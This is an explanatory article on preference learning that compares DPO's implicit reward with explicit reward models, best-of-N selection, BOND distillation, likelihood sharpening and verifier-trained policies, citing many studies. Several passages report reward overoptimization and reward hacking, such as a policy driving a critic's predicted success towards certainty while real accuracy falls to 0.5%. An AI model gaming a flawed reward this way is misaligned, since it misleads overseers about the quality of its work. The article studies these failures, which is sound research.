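Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, separate the two kinds of error by measuring every policy against the target for the true reward. They assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent that target, training on the reward model still finds the best policy available, while direct preference optimization (DPO) can end up with a worse one. If the policy can represent the target but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO finds the optimum, while training on the reward model can fall short.

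A small gap can even protect against such a reward model. In the earlier example, the reward model gave A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose that C is in fact harmful and deserves −2. These are the scores at β = 1 for three policies:

| Policy | Probability of C | Gap from the reward model's target (nats) | Objective under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, untrained | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
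| Partly trained policy | 0.35 | 0.08 | −0.47 |
| Exact match to the target | 0.53 | 0 | −1.09 |

Closing the last 0.08 nats of the gap more than doubles the harm, an example of what researchers call overoptimization. But if the reward model is right about C, the same 0.08 nats are only a loss. A gap appears where the policy confuses prompts or has not finished training, and there is no particular reason to expect the reward model to be wrong there. So when the gap protects against the reward model's errors, it is mostly by luck. A limit on capacity may also keep a policy from learning the more intricate errors, much as restricting an encoder sometimes improved its results on new images.

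A larger β is a deliberate way to get similar protection, because it keeps the target closer to the reference policy. The partly trained policy in the table is exactly the target for β = 2. Screening the policy's answers with the reward model would not help here, because the reward model gives C its highest score.

### Responses that the policy rarely produces

The shortfall is an average over the policy's own responses, so a rare response hardly affects it. If the target gives a dangerous answer a probability of one in 100 million and the policy gives it one in 10,000, the answer is 10,000 times too likely, but this adds less than 0.001 nats to the divergence. In a service that gives a million answers a day, the policy would produce the dangerous answer about 100 times a day, compared with about once in 100 days for the target.

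Training has trouble removing such answers for a related reason. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a standard reinforcement learning update directly lowers a bad response's probability only if the policy has sampled that response. These updates therefore become less frequent as the response becomes rarer. To test this, the researchers trained a small model, DistilGPT2, on the single prompt "This man is a", using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They limited responses to two tokens so they could calculate exactly how likely an output was to contain a word from a list of mostly swear words.

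Standard methods reduced the probability of low-reward outputs quickly at first and then made little further progress. Zhao and colleagues' method trains a second model to find low-reward outputs, then lowers their probability in the policy. This method reached a much lower final probability, although the average reward was nearly identical for all the methods. The experiment used only one prompt, so sharing weights across prompts cannot explain the difference. Most of it must be unfinished optimization, which did not show up in the average reward. An external classifier that screened the finished outputs would catch many of the remaining bad ones, however rare.

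A policy can also leave out good responses with little effect on its training objective. Suppose the target divides its probability equally between two correct solutions, and the policy produces only one. The divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, which lowers the objective by just 0.035 units of reward at β = 0.05. According to Dai and Du, the training objective often favours this kind of omission when the policy cannot match the target exactly. A verifier that screens the policy's answers cannot recover the missing solution, because it never receives that solution to score.

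## Best-of-N selection compared with a policy trained to replace it

Best-of-N is perhaps the simplest way to use a reward model at inference time. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Generating each answer takes about N times the usual compute. Best-of-N distillation avoids this by training a policy to produce, in one attempt, the kind of response that selection would have returned. Both procedures can use the same reference policy and reward model, so comparing them shows fairly directly what is lost when a trained policy replaces selection.

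### The distribution that selection produces

Let F(y) be the probability that a random response from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. If no two responses tie, y wins exactly when the first event happens and the second does not. The probability that selection returns y is therefore

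π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Best-of-4 returns them with probabilities of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59. Its expected reward is 1.53, and its divergence from the reference policy is 0.56 nats. The target distribution with the same divergence, at β ≈ 0.72, has an expected reward of 1.55, the highest possible for any policy that close to the reference. Best-of-4 is almost as good, without using β or computing Z.

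Any particular long answer is extremely unlikely, and in that case the formula becomes N · π_ref(y) · F(y)^(N−1). The logarithm of the winner's F averages −1/N, so the divergence is

log N − (N−1)/N

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many researchers have treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better one certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For A, B and C, the true divergence at N = 16 is 1.47 nats.

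Beirami and colleagues also prove that the formula's error is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats at N = 16. The formula is therefore reliable for essays but not for yes-or-no questions. It also fails for a pass-or-fail verifier, because many responses get the same score. If half of the reference policy's responses pass, the divergence cannot exceed about 0.69 nats, however large N is.

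Best-of-N selection can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, a limit that a trained policy doesn't have.

### How BOND trains a policy to match it

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that best-of-N solves an objective of the usual KL-penalized form. The reward in that objective is essentially log F(y), the logarithm of the response's quantile, and the penalty weight β is 1/(N−1), so N sets the strength of the penalty.

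A response at the 1st percentile has a log-quantile of −4.6, the median response −0.69, and one at the 99th percentile −0.01, so avoiding bad responses matters far more than finding exceptional ones. The log-quantile depends only on rank, so a response with a hugely inflated score gains no more than one that narrowly ranks first. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method more resistant to reward hacking. It may, but ranking does not protect against an exploit that puts a response first.

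To train on this objective, BOND has to estimate a response's quantile, which it does by sampling several responses from the reference policy and counting how many score no higher than the one being judged. The effect of an error in this estimate grows quickly with N. At N = 16, mistaking a quantile of 0.90 for 0.95 more than doubles the response's apparent probability under best-of-N.

BOND trains the policy π to match the best-of-N distribution π_N by minimizing a weighted average of the forward and backward KL divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence. The forward divergence, KL(π_N ‖ π), averages over the responses that selection returns, and minimizing it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on those responses. The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_N), averages over the policy's own responses, and minimizing it amounts to reinforcement learning with the log-quantile as reward.

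The two divergences can differ widely for the same defect. Suppose a policy imitates best-of-16 perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise answers like the reference policy. Its forward divergence is at most 0.05 nats, which suggests near-perfect distillation. But it returns a response from the worse half of the reference distribution 2.5% of the time, whereas real best-of-16 does so once in 65,536 answers. The backward divergence reflects this defect much more strongly, at about 0.48 nats.

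Training with a large N takes a lot of compute, so BOND can also work in rounds. Taking the best of N draws from a best-of-N distribution gives best-of-N². The policy therefore learns best-of-2 of an "anchor" policy, and the improved policy becomes the anchor for the next round. If every round worked perfectly, four rounds would give best-of-16 and ten would give best-of-1,024.

The practical version, J-BOND, draws only one response from the policy and two from the anchor for each prompt. It fine-tunes the policy on the better anchor response and penalizes the policy's response by log 16 if it scores below both. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected penalty is log 2, the same as the log-quantile would give. The anchor's weights are a moving average of the policy's. Google used J-BOND to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

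Sessa and colleagues count not having to fix N beforehand as an advantage, but somebody still has to decide when to stop. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-N converges to the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the higher-scoring response. If nothing pulls the policy back towards the original reference, its distribution collapses onto the top-scoring responses. Mixing some of the reference policy back in at every round avoids this.

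### How close the trained policy comes

Sessa and colleagues tested the distillation on news summaries, using a small T5 language model and N = 8. Training on the Jeffreys divergence reduced both divergences from best-of-8 and raised the summaries' reward quantiles about as much as training on the backward divergence alone. Training on the forward divergence alone raised them less. In single-round runs with N of 4, 8 and 16, reward levelled off, sooner for smaller N, as expected when a policy approaches a fixed target. Repeated rounds continued to raise the reward, with about the same KL divergence for a given reward.

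"BOND: Aligning LLMs with Best-of-N Distillation" plots the remaining mismatch between the trained policy and the best-of-N distribution over training, estimated from 32 samples per prompt. It does not divide this mismatch into approximation gap, amortization gap and unfinished optimization. On Gemma 7B, the paper's J-BOND algorithm earned more reward at a given KL divergence from the reference policy than the standard reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE did at any of four KL penalty strengths. That result compares two ways of amortizing a reward model, so it doesn't show how much either loses relative to best-of-N selection.

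A robotics experiment gives a rough estimate of how much of selection's benefit training can preserve. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) used a vision-language model to sketch a path for a robot's gripper on the camera image. At each decision, the policy proposed several short movements, and the verifier chose the one closest to the path. In simulation, selection raised the average success rate by 12.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning the policy on 656 successful runs made under selection raised its success rate without selection by 9.7 points, about three quarters of that gain.

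The comparison slightly favors training, because keeping only successful runs added information about outcomes that the verifier didn't have. Most of the gain came from stacking blocks, where success rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The average gain on the other three tasks was only 3.6 points. Selection improved little beyond eight candidates.

### Selection by the model's own likelihood

The score used in best-of-N selection can come from the model itself instead of a separate reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study selection by the model's own log-probability for the whole response. They use the term "sharpening" for training a model towards the responses it scores highly.

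Sharpening can't add information about the world. Facts reach the model through its training data, and its weights then determine both the responses it samples and the scores it gives them. By the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from those responses and scores can carry more information about the facts than the weights already held. Sharpening a model that is confidently wrong about a date can therefore only make it more consistent about the wrong date.

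Sharpening can still improve answers because a model's best response may be hard to find. In a small example from Dai and Du, one opening token leads to a single completion with probability 0.4, and another leads to three completions with probability 0.2 each. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, chooses the second opening because its completions total 0.6, so it misses the most likely response. Finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, although computing the probability of any given response is easy. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding finds the most likely response once its probability exceeds 0.5, so in the example training would only need to raise that response's probability from 0.4 to above 0.5.

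Sharpening still depends on sampling the most likely response. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed by methods that can only sample responses and evaluate their likelihoods. The bound rises as the most likely response becomes less probable. Methods that deliberately explore can succeed with far fewer samples for some models with special structure.

Seven models, most of them small, answered up to 256 questions per task in the inference-time tests, with up to 50 samples per question. Choosing the most likely sample always beat drawing one at random. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, though every model improved on at least one task. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 to 20 samples, and for some models accuracy fell as N grew. GPT-3.5 did worse on grade-school arithmetic because short responses tend to have higher likelihood, so selection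 favoured answers that skipped the reasoning.

They then fine-tuned two models on the likeliest of 50 samples for each prompt. These are the gains in accuracy over the original model's greedy answers, as relative percentages:

| Model | Task | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH (competition problems) | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 1.8% |
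| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |

So training can amortize this kind of selection too. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Huang and colleagues chose model-task pairs where selection had worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each run. The Mistral figure also has an uncertainty of 5.6 points.

The same experiments suggest how much an external verifier could add. For most questions, at least one of the 50 samples was correct, so an answer key could have identified it, but selecting by likelihood often failed to. This result is informative for open-ended mathematics but means little for true-or-false questions, where 50 guesses will nearly always include the right answer.

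### Overoptimization under selection and under training

Choosing harder by a flawed reward model eventually makes answers worse. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized against a proxy, and followed the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted two curves:

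best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimizes outputs against a proxy reward model and scores them with a separate "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgment. It fits the change in gold score as d(a − bd) for best-of-N and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and the constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and then fall, and the best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve the gold score, and its gold score also started to fall at a much larger divergence. A trained policy can drift in ways that have little effect on reward, so two policies with the same KL divergence may not have been optimized equally hard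 against the reward model.

In practice, the cost of sampling limits how far best-of-N can move from the base policy. Moving 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per answer, which few developers would pay for. A trained policy can move that far and still generate only one sample per answer, so only the KL penalty or a decision to stop training limits it.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares best-of-N with exponential tilting, the reweighting that defines the target distribution. It trains proxies on M preference comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and records the highest gold reward reached with each as optimization increases. In all ten settings, it fits that peak as a straight line in √(log M). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 40%, so on this fit, large increases in preference data delay overoptimization only modestly. Neither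 method requires training a policy, so the results describe the two targets without any amortization gap.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) provides a sharper contrast between selection and training. Its language model starts from random noise, refines it over many steps into vectors that stand for tokens, and turns these into text only at the end. A second network, the critic, predicts from a half-finished response whether an exact verifier will accept the result. One task was to make 24 from four given numbers. In an offline test, the critic's top-ranked response was correct 94% of the time, compared with 55% by chance.

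Han and colleagues then trained the policy to raise the predictions of the same critic, which had worked very well for selecting responses. When they kept updating the critic with the verifier's results on new responses, the policy's accuracy rose from 44% to about 58%. When they stopped updating it, accuracy peaked at 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%, while the critic's predicted probability of success approached 1.

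The contrast is probably greater here than for ordinary language models, because this policy could follow the critic's gradient directly towards the critic's errors. A policy that learns from sampled text has to generate a response that the critic scores too highly before training can reinforce it. Selection is safer because it can only choose among responses that the original policy generated.

Optimization against the reward model is also easier to reduce with Best-of-N selection than with a trained policy. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang et al., 2026) estimates from logged data how well each value of N would perform. One of its rules picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound on improvement over the reference policy, and this rule has a guarantee against doing harm. If the evidence changes, a developer can replace N = 64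 with N = 8 without retraining or going back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Training the policy for selection

Developers can also keep best-of-N at inference and train the policy to supply candidates for it. Dai and Du describe one such method, by Yinlam Chow and co-workers, which maximizes the reward of the selected response. Only one of the N candidates has to be good, so the others can differ.

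The earlier example of two library versions shows how different the resulting policy can be. Suppose that 60% of programmers use the old version, the policy can't tell which version a prompt needs, and the KL penalty is negligible. A policy trained to answer once should always write code for the old version. These are the success rates when a verifier can test the code:

| Policy | Chance of writing old-version code | Success with one sample | Success with best-of-4 |
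|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer once | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained for best-of-4 | 53% | 51% | 94% |

Restoring the verifier doesn't improve the first policy's results, because its four candidates are all the same. The second policy is worse than the first on its own but much better with the verifier.

*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) starts from the finding that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can lower the quality of best-of-N at large N. It proposes training directly on the expected maximum reward among k samples. Dai and Du report that a search method sampling from a sharpened version of an untrained model's distribution matched reinforcement learning on single answers in the training domain, and did better when allowed several attempts because it kept more diversity.

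Training a policy for best-of-N selection puts nearly all the weight on the best candidates. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a weight of N · F^(N−1) for each response, where F is its reward quantile. At N = 16, the weight is 16 for the best response, about 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 at the median. This encourages rare, high-reward solutions, but a flawed reward model is also likely to make its worst mistakes among the highest-scoring responses. Dai and Du's method can reduce this risk if a more trustworthy reward is available during training. The usual verifier still selects the response, but the better reward determines what the policy learns from it, so the policy can learn to avoid candidates that the verifier overrates.

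A policy trained for one way of generating answers may not improve under another. Han and colleagues tested this by varying how many refinement steps their model took. On a task of combining numbers to reach a target, training with 64 steps raised accuracy from 42.8% to 50.5% when the model also used 64 steps to answer, but only from 23.8% to 24.3% when it used 16.

To spread the improvement, they sampled answers to 50,000 unlabelled problems, kept those that the verifier accepted, and fine-tuned the model on them, repeating this for four rounds. Accuracy then rose to 45.6% with 16 steps and reached 51.4% with 64. Further training made the lower-compute procedure nearly as good as the higher-compute one, but it relied on an exact external verifier to filter the answers in every round.

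## Using the policy's own probabilities as a reward score

Best-of-N selection needs a way to score the candidates. A developer could discard the reward model and still rank responses if the policy's own probabilities contained the reward model's judgments. They do, up to a constant for each prompt, when the policy matches its target distribution exactly, but real policies do not.

### Recovering the reward from the target distribution

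Taking the logarithm of the target formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. For responses A, B and C in the example, at β = 1, it is −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each value is the true reward minus log Z, which is 1.03, so the differences between responses equal the differences in true reward.

The implicit reward loses the level of the scores because Z(x) varies by prompt. Suppose every response to one prompt earns 0 and every response to another earns 2. The target policy equals the reference policy on both prompts, so the implicit reward is zero for every response. The implicit reward can therefore rank responses to the same prompt but cannot show whether the best of them is good enough to use. A reward model has much the same limitation if its training data only compare responses to the same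 prompt, but a test suite or an answer key does not.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this formula. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, derives it from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward difference of 1 thus means a preference 73% of the time. Substituting the formula for r makes Z(x) cancel, since both responses answer the same prompt. DPO then adjusts the policy to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of

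−log σ(β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)))

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate score. It needs no sampling from the policy, and the pairs that the implicit reward ranks most wrongly produce the largest updates.

Because the loss depends only on a difference, the probabilities of both responses can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert describes this as a core problem with DPO. The lost probability has to go to other responses, possibly ones that nobody compared. A policy can therefore become better at ranking its training pairs while generating more text of unknown quality.

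### The error for each response

For a policy π that does not match the target,

β log(π/π_ref) = r − β log Z(x) + β log(π/π*)

The last term is the scoring error. Its average over the policy's own responses is the policy's shortfall, β · KL(π ‖ π*), so the implicit reward overrates them on average. The error's average over the target's responses is −β · KL(π* ‖ π), so the implicit reward underrates those on average. The error on a single response can be arbitrarily large in either direction.

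If the policy makes the dangerous answer 10,000 times too likely, the implicit reward at β = 1 overrates that answer by 9.2, although this hardly affects the average. If the reference policy gave the answer the same probability as the trained policy does, the answer's implicit reward is exactly zero, which looks unremarkable. The implicit reward also underrates good responses that the policy has stopped producing. If the target gives a correct solution a probability of one half and the policy gives it one in a million, the implicit reward is 13.1 too low. A policy with a small average shortfall can therefore be a very poor judge of text it would rarely write, such as another model's answer.

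The policy that could not distinguish the two library versions stayed identical to the reference policy, so its implicit reward is zero for every response and the information in the reward model's scores is lost.

A policy can also learn a score that points the wrong way. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO finds the closest match to people's preferences among the implicit rewards that the policy's weights can express. How it measures closeness depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. In their example, three responses start out equally likely, and the policy has a single adjustable number θ, which makes their probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Call the responses D, E and F. Nearly all the comparisons are between D and F. With β = 1, DPO fits those comparisons perfectly at θ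 = 1:

| Response | True reward | True reward relative to F | Implicit reward relative to F | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| E | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.09 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

Raising D above F forces E, the best response, below both. The average true reward falls from 2.00 to 1.85, and more data of the same kind would not help. Training the same policy on the true reward would move θ in the opposite direction and favour E. Language models have many adjustable parameters, but sharing them across many prompts ties responses together in a similar way. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the DPO loss so that it can fit such data without distorting the policy. Their version consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

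### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

An explicit reward model usually starts from the same kind of language model but has an extra layer that outputs a score. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, training each on one of three preference datasets. They measured how often each reward model gave the preferred response the higher score on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets.

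On familiar data, the explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, averaging 76.6% and 76.7% over the nine combinations of model and training set. On unfamiliar data, they averaged 66.3% and 63.5%. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and over 90% of those on unfamiliar data, by up to 7 points. The model that was more accurate on familiar data could also be less accurate on unfamiliar data. When Gemma-7B was trained on a dataset of conversations with the assistant Claude, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit one on held-out conversations but 2.0 points less accurate on unfamiliar data.

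The explicit models were not very robust either, losing about 10 points on unfamiliar data. They also did not always beat the implicit ones. When Gemma-2B was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the implicit version averaged 60.1% on the RewardBench tests and the explicit version 56.3%. With either of the other two training sets, the explicit version led by 6 to 7 points.

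A few points of accuracy can matter a lot when the scores feed back into training. Lin and colleagues sampled new responses from a small DPO-trained policy, ranked them with either an explicit reward model or the policy's own implicit reward, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was initially 10.1%. After two rounds, it rose to 13.9% with the explicit model but only 11.1% with the implicit reward.

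A more recent but less controlled test found a larger difference. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote prompts that each call for one of four differently styled responses, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. An explicit 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, while the implicit reward of the family's DPO-trained model ranked 55.4% correctly. The two models may have been trained on different data, which could explain part of the difference.

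### Sensitivity to particular words

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared explicit and implicit reward models that had the same data, loss and starting model and differed only in how they computed the score. The explicit model applied a linear function to the hidden representation, the list of numbers the network computes after reading the prompt and response. The implicit model used the log-ratio of probabilities.

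Suppose the reference policy answers a question with "yes" or "no" 40% of the time each, and with "certainly" or "nope" 10% of the time each. If training on a preference for "yes" over "no" raises the unnormalized score of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1, the probability of "yes" rises to 71%, while "certainly" and "nope" both fall to 7%. Their implicit rewards are equal, at −0.43 for β = 1, so they don't indicate which of the two words agrees. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if its hidden representation of "certainly" resembles that of "yes".

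Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed hidden representations, the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from training, however good the representations are. For longer responses, they show that a training step can lower the implicit reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one. This happens because raising the probability of one token takes probability from others that would fit in the same place, often its synonyms.

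They first tested this with statements that a model had to agree or disagree with. After training on a few handwritten replies, both kinds of reward model ranked those replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing. Rankings can therefore reverse, but this test doesn't measure how often they do. There were only two paraphrases of each kind, and both of the agreeing ones began with "My", as did half of the disagreeing replies in training, which may have made the reversal unusually complete.

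The larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. These are the average accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
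| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models scored higher than the implicit ones on every version of the chat data. But paraphrasing lowered both kinds' scores by 6 to 7 points, and translation lowered the explicit models' scores more, so the table does not show that new wording especially harms implicit rewards. The results from models trained on RewardMATH are stronger evidence that it does. Both kinds reached 97% on new pairs from that dataset, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in different text, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

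The implicit models' success on mathematics and code after training on chat is harder to explain, and Razin and colleagues leave the question open. Learning what makes a solution correct probably contributed little, since accuracy on the same RewardBench mathematics pairs was 73.7% after training on chat and 51.5% after training on mathematics. The models trained on mathematics also did about equally badly on chat, with accuracies between 43% and 49%.

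The 10-point difference on new chat pairs conflicts with the near-tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. The amount of training data may explain the conflict, since their datasets had at least 20,000 pairs. If so, more preference data may remove the implicit reward's disadvantage on familiar text but not on unfamiliar text.

The pattern remained when the explicit model used the representations at every token and when the implicit model dropped the reference policy, so neither of these differences between the two kinds of reward model explains the results. Models trained to output "Yes" or "No" after reading a response, with the probability of "Yes" as the score, also handled new wording better than the implicit models. A language model can therefore score responses well using the probability of an ordinary word, if the score does not depend on how likely the model is to write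 the response.

In all these experiments, preference training had fitted the implicit reward directly to chosen and rejected responses. A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns only from its own samples, so its implicit reward may well be less accurate on other responses.

### Is verifying easier to learn than generating?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain the advantage of a separate reward model differently. They ask why it helps at all, since a reward model trained on a set of preferences cannot contain more information about those preferences than the data do. They prove that DPO and training on a reward model give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions and training finds the optimum.

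In practice the results differed. Swamy and colleagues used two methods to train models to summarize Reddit posts, keeping the preferences, starting model and optimizer the same. The first method ran DPO directly on the preferences. The second trained an explicit reward model, sampled 25 summaries per post, and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model ranked best and worst. The second method won by 10 to 12 percentage points in GPT-4o's judgments when they varied the amount of preference data. Extra passes over the original data did not close the gap, and nearly tripling the number of posts used for sampling barely improved the second method.

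Their explanation is a generation-verification gap, which exists when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Researchers use the term in several senses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) defines a model as having a gap if, for some N, the response it picks from N of its own is better than a single draw. In creative writing, that gap was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the gap to the difference between recognizing and recalling a fact, and also cites tasks where models generate better than they verify.

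Swamy and colleagues argue that the important difference is how much data learning takes. A rule for recognizing good summaries may be simple even if the best way of writing them is complicated, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples. Training on the reward model then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules. The implicit reward lacks this advantage because it is a sum of token scores, and to get each one right the policy needs the soft value of the unfinished text, which depends on every possible ending.

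Several of their results fit this account. Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones, even on held-out pairs from the training distribution. A DPO-trained policy could improve its summaries by using its implicit reward to select among its own samples, but selecting with an explicit reward model worked better. A reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well at selection as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging these summaries is simple.

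Shi and colleagues provide some theoretical support, using a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a suitable reward-learning method has an error of at most order √(k log d / n). Ignoring constants, with d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these bounds are 0.10 and 0.03. For the same d and k, the separate reward model's bound is smaller only until n reaches about a million. Razin and colleagues also object that the reward-learning method is tailored to this reward.

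### What the experiments can decide

The two accounts differ on why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately. Swamy and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning to generate, while Razin and colleagues attribute it to implicit rewards' dependence on particular words.

To test the first explanation, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one exists unless P = NP. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with one correct and one incorrect route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, and the explicit model ranked 98.0% correctly. Yet the policy behind the implicit reward generated no correct routes, even for the training networks.

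They also prove that an implicit reward can separate every right answer from every wrong one by a margin δ while the probability of generating a right answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ is 2β, a chance of one in a million becomes about seven in a million. But the odds of a right answer must rise by at least the same factor, so a policy with a large enough margin will usually generate right answers. At δ = 20β, a policy that started at one in a million would answer correctly more than 99% of the time. If a policy separates the tested answers by that much and still never generates a right one, it must be misjudging wrong answers outside the test.

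The experiment shows that accurate ranking doesn't require the ability to generate, but it can't rule out that the policy's generation improved somewhat. A random ordering of ten points has a chance of about 1 in 180,000 of tracing a given cycle, and the researchers sampled one route per network in each of three runs, about 3,600 in total. Even a policy ten times better than chance would probably not have produced a correct route. Both reward models were also close to perfect, so the results reveal little about whether one needs less data, which is the subject of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may explain why DPO often produces worse policies, but not that it explains why implicit rewards are less accurate.

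Swamy and colleagues tested their account on two tasks where verifying a summary should be no easier than generating one. The first was to write two-word summaries. The second used summaries of normal length but scored them by ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A reward model for the second task has to encode roughly what the human summary says, and that information would make it easy to write a good summary. As predicted, the advantage of the separate reward model almost disappeared on the first task, falling to at most about 1 percentage point, and disappeared completely on the second.

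The ROUGE-L result doesn't favour either account, because sensitivity to exact words should do little harm when exact words determine the score. The two-word result fits Swamy and colleagues' account better, because Razin and colleagues' proof about unseen words applies even to the shortest responses. But that experiment compared the quality of the trained policies, not how accurately each reward model ranked summaries. Measuring both kinds of reward model's accuracy on two-word summaries, using test words that never appeared in training, would distinguish the two explanations. If the explicit model still ranked summaries more accurately, that would point to sensitivity to exact words, while a tie would point to the difficulty of generating summaries.

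## Training a policy to predict an external verifier's verdict

The implicit reward is a by-product of how likely a policy is to write a response. A developer can instead train the policy explicitly to score responses, using an external verifier's verdicts as labels. This is the most favourable case for internalizing a verifier, because the external verifier keeps supplying true labels throughout training.

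When a developer trains a policy on mathematics problems with known answers, a simple program already marks every sampled solution right or wrong, so collecting labels takes almost no extra work. But nobody has an answer key for a user's new question, so these marks are unavailable when someone has to choose among several candidate answers or decide whether to trust one. A separate reward model could judge the answers instead, but the developer would have to train, store and run a second network.

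Using a verifier's verdicts as rewards does not by itself train a policy to judge solutions well. In *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 24.0% of problems, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. When it graded its own solutions, 26.8% of its verdicts were right, barely more than if it had approved every solution.

### How LaSeR reads a score from one token

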